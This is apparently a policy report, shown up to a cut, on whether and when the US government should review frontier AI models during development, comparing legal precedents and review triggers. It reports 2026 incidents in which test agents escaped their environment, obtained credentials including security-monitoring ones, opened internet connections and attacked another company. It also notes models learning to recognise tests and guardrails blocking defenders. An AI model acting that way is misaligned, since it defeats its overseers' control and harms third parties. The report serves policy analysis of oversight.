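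A gap measured in months also leaves out models that companies never release, such as OpenAI's research model, because they have no launch date from which to calculate a lead. That model may not have been far ahead of the public models in raw ability, since it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. But it mattered a great deal that OpenAI ran both models without their usual safeguards and let some agents work on a problem far longer than its customers can.

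The July incidents are good evidence for AFPI's claim that a company can run a model in more dangerous ways than its customers can, but poor evidence for its claim that companies hold secret capabilities far beyond anything on sale. The first claim would remain true even if companies' internal models were no more capable than the ones they sell.

AFPI also argues that defenders outside the company need access to the newest models. Hugging Face's experience gives this some support. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and reconstructed the attack in hours. A stronger American model might have helped, but the immediate problem was the restrictions on models already available, and earlier government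 review would not have removed them.

### Theft and unauthorized access

The summer's incidents added little direct evidence that foreign states are stealing unreleased models. The public case still depends heavily on insiders' beliefs and on thefts of other material, such as the documents Linwei Ding took from Google.

The incidents showed how weak a leading company's defenses could be. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for several internal systems, including some used for security monitoring. On 19 July, one group of agents created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to traffic from the internet. A model under test could therefore give an outside thief a way in without anyone intending it.

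The comparison with a foreign hacker is imperfect because the agents started inside OpenAI's research environment, with software tools and shared credentials. Most hackers would first have to get in. A disloyal employee would start from a position more like the agents', so the incident is probably better evidence about the insider threat than about remote theft.

After the attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This was sensible, but it means that a model capable of breaking into another company had less protection while staff were testing it. This evidence supports securing a model before creating it, as METR argued in 2025, more than it supports a review that starts after training.

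## What earlier US review systems show

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies training or planning to train very large AI models. The survey began a reporting system that covered earlier stages of a model's development than AFPI's proposals do. President Trump ended the system a year later. In other fields, federal agencies have spent decades deciding whether to intervene before someone creates a dangerous thing or only before it reaches other people.

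### The Biden administration's reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It directed the commerce secretary to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that met this definition was covered even if its developer had added safeguards.

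In practice the duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Companies had to report their current and planned training, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both the weights and the training process from attackers. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Officials could use this information to check the developers' reports, since a company can't train a model of this size without such a cluster.

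In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would make reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above the threshold planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped training such models would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

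Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. This supports the view that notification is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run.

Under the rule, officials could ask about a training run but could not stop it. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about the country's ability to supply its military, so it justified the reports mainly as a way to learn whether defense suppliers would have safe and reliable models. The answers were confidential, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether officials learned anything useful from the 2024 survey.

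President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that attention then turned to the projects already under way. On 23 January, a second order (White House, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The reporting system was created by executive order and lasted less than 15 months.

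The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) made CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for voluntary tests before and after public release. According to the law firm Covington, the institute had to seek at least two frontier models to test. The Biden system therefore combined compulsory notice of training with voluntary testing near release. The Trump administration dropped the notice and kept the testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but the newer order does not require anyone to report a training run.

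Biden's rule would have helped only a little in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI's research model exceeded the threshold, officials would have known about it before it was finished. But they would probably not have learned in time that agents were escaping, because quarterly reporting suits training plans but is too slow for accidents. Commerce could ask about any risk to national security, which would arguably include the escape that OpenAI had seen by 26 May. However, the next quarterly notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and OpenAI would then have had another month to answer questions.

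### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, explicitly covers models that only their developers use. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

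The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't block a model or demand to test one, and the company carries out the assessments. The revenue test also exempts Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, from reporting on internal use.

SB 53's future depends partly on Washington. In December 2025, the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 was still in force in the summer of 2026, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared the Hugging Face incident with the law's reporting thresholds. According to Khan, OpenAI's June blueprint would write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law and override the states' own versions. California's reporting requirement could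 then become a federal one.

The European Union's AI Act has an earlier trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers will often know before training begins, because they reserve their chips in advance. A developer that has notified the Commission may then argue that its model should be exempt.

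The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing it with fines. But the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and it largely excludes research and development before that point. It would probably not cover a model that a company never intends to sell, such as OpenAI's research model. The European rule can therefore apply to a model before it exists, provided the developer plans to release it.

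### Reactors and nuclear secrets

Nobody may start building a nuclear power reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company submits its design and site details, and the commission's engineers check whether the reactor would be safe. This review takes place years before the reactor holds any fuel. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and received its permit in December 2023. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

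The commission's power is hard to evade because building without a permit is illegal and a reactor is hard to hide. A very large data center is also hard to hide, but it looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

The comparison is weaker because reviewers can learn much less from a training plan than from a reactor design. Engineers can calculate a reactor's heat, pressure and likely faults from drawings, whereas Mythos's hacking skills were unplanned. Even the new 18-month limit would be very long in AI, where new frontier models appear every few months.

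Under the traditional US procedure, a company needs one permit to build a nuclear reactor and a separate license to operate it, although it can now apply for both together. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham nuclear plant in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion, but a dispute over how to evacuate the area kept the plant from ever operating commercially. An AI developer that had permission to train a model, but no assurance that it could use it, could likewise spend money on a model it was never able to use.

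The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons more strictly. Data on how to design the weapons or make the material for them is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret." The Energy Department decides what to declassify. In 2001 it classified a private Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium as restricted data.

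The "born secret" rule is the closest American precedent for AFPI's claim that a model matters to national security from the moment it is trained. But the rule controls who may share information without requiring anyone to tell officials that the information exists. A developer could hold a "born secret" model for months before the government learned of it, so AFPI's proposal would still need a duty to report.

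Classification would also work badly for model weights because, unlike a bomb design, they have many ordinary uses. The same weights can be used to attack a network, repair it, or write a company's accounting software. If the weights became classified at the end of training, most of the engineers who made them would lack the clearance to keep working on them.

Secrecy also cannot stop other people from making the same discovery. In March 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case in September after other publications printed similar material. American controls on a new model would have the same problem as soon as a foreign developer built an equally capable one.

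### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US government had helped pay for the work, but its biosecurity advisers examined the results only when the teams were about to publish. In December the advisers recommended leaving out the methods, but the following March they changed their minds, and both papers appeared.

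By then the viruses were already in the laboratories. A review at publication could limit who learned how to make them, but it could not prevent an accident or a theft. METR and AFPI make the same argument about AI models. Policy on pathogens later moved toward earlier review. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments of this kind. From 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services had to review any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before funding it.

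That system reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because it depended on funding officials to refer them. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, required scientists and their universities to identify risky work themselves and the federal funder to approve the most dangerous projects before they began. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the early September deadline.

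The government's leverage comes mostly from grants, so these policies largely don't cover privately funded laboratories. Separate rules require federal approval for certain experiments with listed germs and toxins that are especially dangerous, regardless of who funds the work. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so officials have no grant to withhold. Officials could attach conditions to federal contracts, but a company could decline the contracts.

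Biologists also usually know what they are trying to make, so a reviewer can learn an experiment's aim from the proposal. A list of forbidden AI experiments would miss abilities that emerge as a side effect, and a list broad enough to include them would cover most frontier training.

Reviewers of pathogen research consider where the work will take place and how the laboratory will contain it, as well as the organism itself. A similar check on AI testing in July might have found the open internet connections behind the Anthropic and Meta incidents.

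### Patents and cryptography

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a patent application may trigger a national security review. The Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, the agencies can renew it, and the inventor can ask for compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many on inventions that the government paid for.

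Officials see an invention only if the inventor applies for a patent. A company that keeps its invention as a trade secret never has to show it to them. AI developers keep their weights and most of their training methods as trade secrets, so patent review would rarely cover these. The 30-day window in the June 2026 order has much the same gap.

Secrecy orders caused a dispute over cryptography, the science of codes, in the late 1970s. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. The director of the National Security Agency, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a cooperative arrangement. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials, which proposed in 1981 that researchers send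 their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors would not have to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Many researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The arrangement depended on that restraint because the agency could not enforce its requests. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at the company. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

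The voluntary AI framework involves the same agency but a much smaller group. A handful of companies are easier to supervise than a whole academic field, and they have more to lose, since Commerce has already used export controls against one of them. But the August framework reportedly exempts open models, and publishing a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to publishing a paper. The academics of 1981 sent in their work because they could not undo publication, and publishing weights is the only kind of model release that can't be undone.

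### Drug trials

A company can invent a drug, manufacture it and test it on animals without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it needs permission before giving the drug to people. The company submits its evidence and a plan for the trial, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. After the trials, the agency does a separate, much longer review before the drug can go on sale.

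The earlier checkpoint dates from the thalidomide disaster. In 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence and kept the drug off the market. But the company could give it to doctors as an experiment without the FDA's permission, and it supplied more than a thousand of them. Several of their pregnant patients had babies with severe birth defects. Review before sale had not covered this experimental use, so the government extended its control back to the first human trial.

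Congress made another change in 1962, requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before it could go on sale. Until then, a drug could go on sale automatically after a waiting period if the agency did not object. Critics who expect voluntary AI review to turn into licensing could cite this history, because OpenAI's plan would also let a model go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. However, the old drug rule lasted 24 years, and the change followed a disaster.

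Proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually concern final approval before sale. David Sacks objected to the idea in June and warned that the US led China by only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The FDA commonly takes ten months or more to review a finished drug, so a similar wait for each AI model could outlast that lead. A wait like the 30 days the FDA requires before human trials would be much shorter than the lead Sacks described.

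That first human trial is the more useful comparison for the dispute about timing. Its nearest equivalent in AI is when a company's staff begin to use a new model for real work. A rule based on that point would leave companies free to train models but require them to show test results and safeguards before wide internal use, which is close to the minimum METR wanted.

Even that would have come too late to prevent the July attack, which took place during testing. The corresponding stage in drug development is laboratory and animal work, which the FDA mostly leaves alone. It can do so because a compound cannot escape from a laboratory on its own. The rules for pathogens are a better guide for AI models under test.

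Sexton blurs some of these differences by arguing that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The government reviews reactors before anyone builds them and drugs before anyone takes them. Carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, and the government checks afterwards. Of the three, only drug review clearly resembles the pre-launch veto that Sexton wants.

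### Foreign investment

On 3 August 2026 the America First Policy Institute published a Wall Street Journal op-ed proposing the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as a model for regulating AI. The institute praised President Trump for removing red tape but argued that advanced models were already conducting cyberattacks and that Beijing's engineers were working to steal those capabilities. CFIUS suits that combination of views because most American businesses never deal with it and its job is to protect American technology from foreigners.

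The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together several agencies under the Treasury Department and answers to the president (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025, *CFIUS and America First Investment*). Its work starts with certain transactions in which a foreign-controlled entity wants a stake in an American company, according to *CFIUS and A.I* (2019) in the Georgetown Law Technology Review. A 2018 law widened its reach, and CyberScoop reports that it can now review anything from the takeover of a large firm to an influential minority stake in a startup, including deals that involve AI models.

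Most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are voluntary, though declarations are mandatory for some deals. *Take the Money and Run* (Floyd, 2025) describes what discourages American companies from filing voluntarily. A full review takes up to 45 days, an investigation can add another 45, and the president then has 15 days to decide. The committee can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can forbid it.

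Companies still file because CFIUS can review an unreported deal even years after it closes, while a deal it has cleared is normally safe from later challenge. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without asking for a review, and in 2019 CFIUS made it agree to sell the app.

AI developers get no such protection. Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5, but the government still imposed the export controls. Developers would have more reason to submit a model early if they knew that officials could reopen the review only on new evidence. This protection is probably the most useful thing AI policy could borrow from CFIUS, and it would work for internal models as well as those about to go on sale.

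Companies under CFIUS review need a favorable decision from people close to the president, and they seldom go to court. As of 2019, the committee had been party to only one lawsuit, according to Zimmerman in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. In June 2025, President Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel after the companies gave the government a "golden share," which carries a veto over some business decisions. MLex's *CFIUS politicization, state CFIUS copycats foreshadow 2026* describes 2025 as the year that ended any illusion that the process was above politics. The Nippon Steel deal lends some support to Loesel's fear that officials will trade permission for concessions.

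The Treasury has been working on a faster review process for investors it already knows, the subject of *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy institute. ITIF also wants Congress to pass a new law that is tougher on China. A similar process for AI might give quicker reviews to developers with a good security record. That would save officials time, but it would also favor the largest companies, which have had the most chances to build such a record.

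The main difficulty with AFPI's comparison is that training a model isn't a transaction. When an American company trains a model with its own money and chips, there is no foreign buyer and nothing to file. Biden's 2024 memorandum told CFIUS to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to AI training techniques, and MLex (2026) reports that AI agents and data centers had become a top concern for the committee by June 2026. Officials could therefore use CFIUS review to protect the knowledge behind an unreleased model from a foreign investor, but not from a spy or a disloyal employee, the people AFPI worries about most. To cover undisclosed models, AFPI would have to add the capability trigger from its July paper. It could then take the committee, the deadlines and perhaps the protection for companies that file from CFIUS, but not the rule for when review should begin.

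### Which systems reach creation

The table sorts these systems by the earliest point at which they apply. SB 53 is in the second group because its reports concern how a company uses a model, although a company becomes subject to the law by training one.

| System | What starts it | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaches creation** | | |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A planned or current training run above 10^26 operations | Require reports |
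| EU AI Act | A training threshold met or foreseen, for models meant for the European market | Require notice, then demand access |
| Reactor permits | A plan to build | Refuse permission |
| Restricted nuclear data | The creation of the information | Punish disclosure |
| Pathogen research policy | A proposal for a risky experiment | Refuse funding |
| **Reaches only use or transfer** | | |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use of a large model | Require risk summaries |
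| Drug trials | A plan to test on people | Forbid the trial |
| Patent secrecy | A patent application | Order secrecy |
| Cryptography papers | A paper ready to publish | Ask for changes |
| CFIUS | A foreign investment | Set conditions or block the deal |

The review systems that can stop people from creating something depend on two conditions that AI development mostly lacks. Reactor engineers and biologists can judge much of the danger from a plan, and the government controls something the applicant needs, either a permit for a large and visible building site or a research grant. These precedents therefore do little to support licensing the training of AI models. They better support a notification requirement, which both the Biden administration and the European Union applied to training without claiming to know in advance what a model could do.

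The current US framework belongs in the second group. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials did not want early versions of models.

The US government first reviewed both drugs and pathogens near the point of release. After a scare in each field, it moved the review earlier, to the stage where the danger had appeared. That stage was the first human trial for drugs and the experiment itself for viruses. In the AI incidents of 2026, the danger appeared while companies were testing their models, so a government that followed the same pattern would start by inspecting the test environments.

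## What event would trigger a review

A law that started review before a model's release would have to name the event that triggers the review. Developers don't create a model at one identifiable moment, so "the creation of a new model" is not a clear trigger. Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on a planned training run, the computing power used in training, a score on the government's classified hacking tests, an improvement on the company's own best model, or the size of the company.

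### Why "a new model" is hard to define

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and staff could test or use any of them. The developer can also train an old model further. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter inferred from published data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this, and guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, lawmakers would have to decide whether Fable 5.2 counts as a new model.

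Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on an index that Anthropic calculates from many tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI had given o1 much more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. A rule that counted only pretraining would treat the two as nearly the same model.

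Companies keep some models internal for a long time or never release them. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

Developers also combine existing models and add software that lets the models use tools, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). If every small adjustment made a model "new", each one would require a filing, but a looser definition could miss the change that made a system dangerous.

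### A planned training run

A rule triggered by plans to train a model gives officials the earliest warning. They learn of the model before anyone can steal it, while the developer still has time to improve security, and whether or not the company intends to release it. The Biden administration's reporting rule covered plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations.

But the size of a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article also describes how companies use a lot of computing power on experiments before committing to a large run. Each experiment could fall below a review threshold based on run size, even if together they produced the most important advance.

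A company could avoid the rule by planning several training runs just under the threshold and later continuing the most successful one. It might do this without meaning to evade the rule, since plans change when training goes well. Officials could compare the plans with data center records, but they would find the discrepancy only after training had begun.

### Computing power used

If review is triggered by the number of computing operations a company has performed, the government doesn't have to guess at the company's plans. This trigger still covers models the company never releases, and the government can check the company's figures against chip records.

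A review that started at 10^26 operations would miss most of one leading developer's products. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, according to Kaplan. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cited a clarification by another Anthropic executive. The largest models, perhaps Mythos and Fable, may have used more. In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10^26 and that future models would be much bigger, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

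Lowering the threshold brings in other companies. In October 2026 David Sacks criticized a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be true of the largest models, but most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the threshold he criticized. There may be no threshold that covers those models and exempts most startups.

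Any threshold based on the size of a training run also becomes outdated. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a run of a given size, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from a smaller run.

The computing power used in training is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include computing power used to generate artificial training data or to repeat training after a failure. They also asked how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger, covered one. A company near the threshold would choose the answers that kept it below. The count also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model, although many models perform better when they have longer to work on a problem.

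In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that companies log everything their chips do. They concluded that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Such audits would make hidden training harder, but someone would still have to decide which events trigger a review.

### A score on a classified benchmark

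The June executive order uses tests of hacking skill to decide which models are covered. These tests measure one of the dangers directly, so coverage depends on how skilled a model is, regardless of its size.

A trigger based on a hacking test misses other dangers, and it works only if someone runs the test. A company that wanted to delay review could put off testing, or test a version with poor tools and little time. The public currently depends on developers to look for dangerous abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan made the broader objection that rules based on such abilities give developers a reason not to look.

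Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI documented this with MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, after which companies mostly stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If the same happened to the hacking tests, a threshold that once identified a few exceptional models would soon include ordinary ones, and the scores would no longer show which was the most dangerous. The National Security Agency would have to keep replacing the tests and resetting the threshold.

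### The company's own best

Under AFPI's trigger, a review begins when a model matches or beats the company's own best score on those classified tests. The standard rises as the company's models improve, so officials don't have to set a fixed score. It also covers unfinished and unreleased models.

Developers could still game this threshold, although AFPI presents it as one they could not game further. A company could train and disclose one specialized hacking model, then build more capable general models that escape the rule because they score slightly lower on hacking. It could also delay testing, as it could under a fixed threshold.

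The rule does not cover a weaker model that is dangerous for some other reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined a company whose weaker model contains secret biology information that its most powerful model lacks. The weaker model would never count as the company's best, although the two together could be dangerous.

When test scores are close to the maximum, nearly every version of a model will tie with the company's best, so an "at or above" trigger would send them all to review. Combining many tests would help. The notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale, so that harder tests can replace easy ones while new scores remain comparable with old ones. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses its own version with hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public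 ones. That matters little for AFPI's purpose, because each company is compared only with itself.

### The company itself

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer, which avoids having to define a model. In their example, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. A covered company's duties, which include vetting staff and protecting research secrets, would apply to everything it does.

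They compared this to bank regulation. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. The comparison fits the summer's incidents well, since a carelessly set up test environment made the same models far more dangerous. A spending threshold could also cover Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, if the company spends enough.

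The weakness of a trigger based on AI research spending is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they had no good answer for that case. A developer could also try to avoid review by dividing its spending among several firms. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and with so few developers, the split would be easy to spot. Disputes over which expenses count as AI research seem more likely.

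A rule that covers a company must also specify what the company tells officials, and when. California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, even though the law was written for companies like OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that companies report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. Between reports, companies would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. This would avoid having to decide whether the result was a new model, but "major" and "large" would still need definitions.

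Ball later criticized the June order as groundwork for licensing. That criticism is compatible with the paper, which left open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a developer starts training on 1 January from one of its older models and uses 6 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace over five months. Every two weeks, starting on 15 January, it saves a version that beats the company's previous best. The fifth, on 12 March, is the first to pass the government's hacking threshold. The developer tests each version immediately and releases the model to partners on 1 June. It spent more than $1 billion on AI research the year before. The size of this hypothetical run is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

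| Trigger | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Planned run above 10^26 operations | Never |
| Planned run above 10^25 operations | Before 1 January |
| 10^26 operations used | Never |
| 10^25 operations used | About 26 January |
| Classified hacking threshold | 12 March |
| At or above the company's best | 15 January, then every two weeks |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Already in force, with a first monthly report at the end of January |
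| Planned release, as under the June order | 2 May at the earliest |

The counting rules could change one of these answers. If the older model had used 5 × 10^25 operations and officials added them to the total, the developer would pass 10^26 in early May. Review would then begin a few weeks before release and two months after the model passed the hacking threshold.

The hacking threshold gives officials more than eleven weeks before release, but only because this developer tests every version. If the developer tested only the version it meant to release, officials might learn nothing until late May.

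### How many reviews this would require

If the company produced an improved version every two weeks, AFPI's rule would trigger 26 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, the longest period in the June order, about two would be running at any time, and the company would have two better versions by the time each review ended. Five such companies would need 130 reviews a year, with about eleven running at once. CAISI, which had completed only about 40 assessments in all by early May, would then have fewer than three employees for each review under way.

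Officials could cut the load by ignoring small gains. If they reviewed a version only when it beat the last one they had reviewed by at least as much as the company usually gains in eight weeks, each company would have six or seven reviews a year, and the five together would have fewer than three running at once. The comparison must be with the last version reviewed, not the previous version, because otherwise a company could improve indefinitely in small steps without triggering a review.

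Kaplan gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. If a review required an improvement of at least five points, officials who had reviewed 3.5 would have skipped 3.6 and reviewed 3.7. But a small rise in the overall score could hide a large jump in one skill, so hacking and biology would need their own minimums.

With periodic reporting, the workload would not depend on the pace of development. If each of the five companies reported monthly and officials tested its best model once a quarter, officials would receive 60 reports and run 20 tests a year, with fewer than two tests running at once. In the hypothetical case, the version that passed the threshold on 12 March would appear in the report at the end of that month, and officials could test it in April.

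The drawback is that staff could use a dangerous version for up to a month before officials heard of it. Requiring companies to report at once when a model passes the hacking threshold would shorten this delay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other things the reports could contain, including how much of the research AI does itself, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to check such figures.

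### Forecasting danger before training

If developers could predict a model's abilities from its training plan, officials could do much of their review before training began. Developers can predict some things. Kaplan wrote that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

However, the overall trend can change suddenly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An outsider who had extended the old trend at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated the next year's models. OpenAI's own researchers, who knew what they were changing, may have done better. The philosopher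 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Small experiments can also mislead because some training methods help little in small runs but a lot at full scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves about a tenth of the computing power in a small run but makes a very large run four times as efficient.

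Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss doesn't show which skills will appear. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to about 0.7, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A planned training run can justify asking a company about its security, but it gives officials little basis for judging whether the model will be dangerous.

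### Measuring danger during training

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers already track loss throughout pretraining, so reaching such a limit could also trigger a government review.

A review trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress for nearly three years. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses because the gains between them came almost entirely after pretraining. Kaplan raised the same objection and added that companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be riskier.

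Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers the average loss per token, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to a shared limit than it is, as Davidmanheim pointed out.

Officials could test saved versions directly for dangerous skills, but Ball and Ramakrishnan say a model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still changing. A version that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools may fail tasks that it could do after a little more training. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role policymakers expected of them. Pachocki now expects models to get better at recognizing tests, which would make good behavior in a test less reassuring.

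Closer access helps only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to combine it. Government testers might be able to see such evidence without publishing it, but they would have the same trouble interpreting it.

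## Whether the government could lawfully require review of development

Congress has never passed a law requiring AI developers to report a model, give government testers access to it or ask permission to train it. To require any of these now, officials would have to rely on older laws about military supplies, exports, foreign threats and government purchasing. The table shows what each law would let them require for an unreleased model.

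| Existing power | Notification | Access | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Good basis | Arguable | Almost none |
| Export controls | Through license applications | As a condition of a license | Over foreign staff only |
| Emergency economic powers | For foreign dealings | Weak | Weak |
| Government contracts | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |

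### The Defense Production Act

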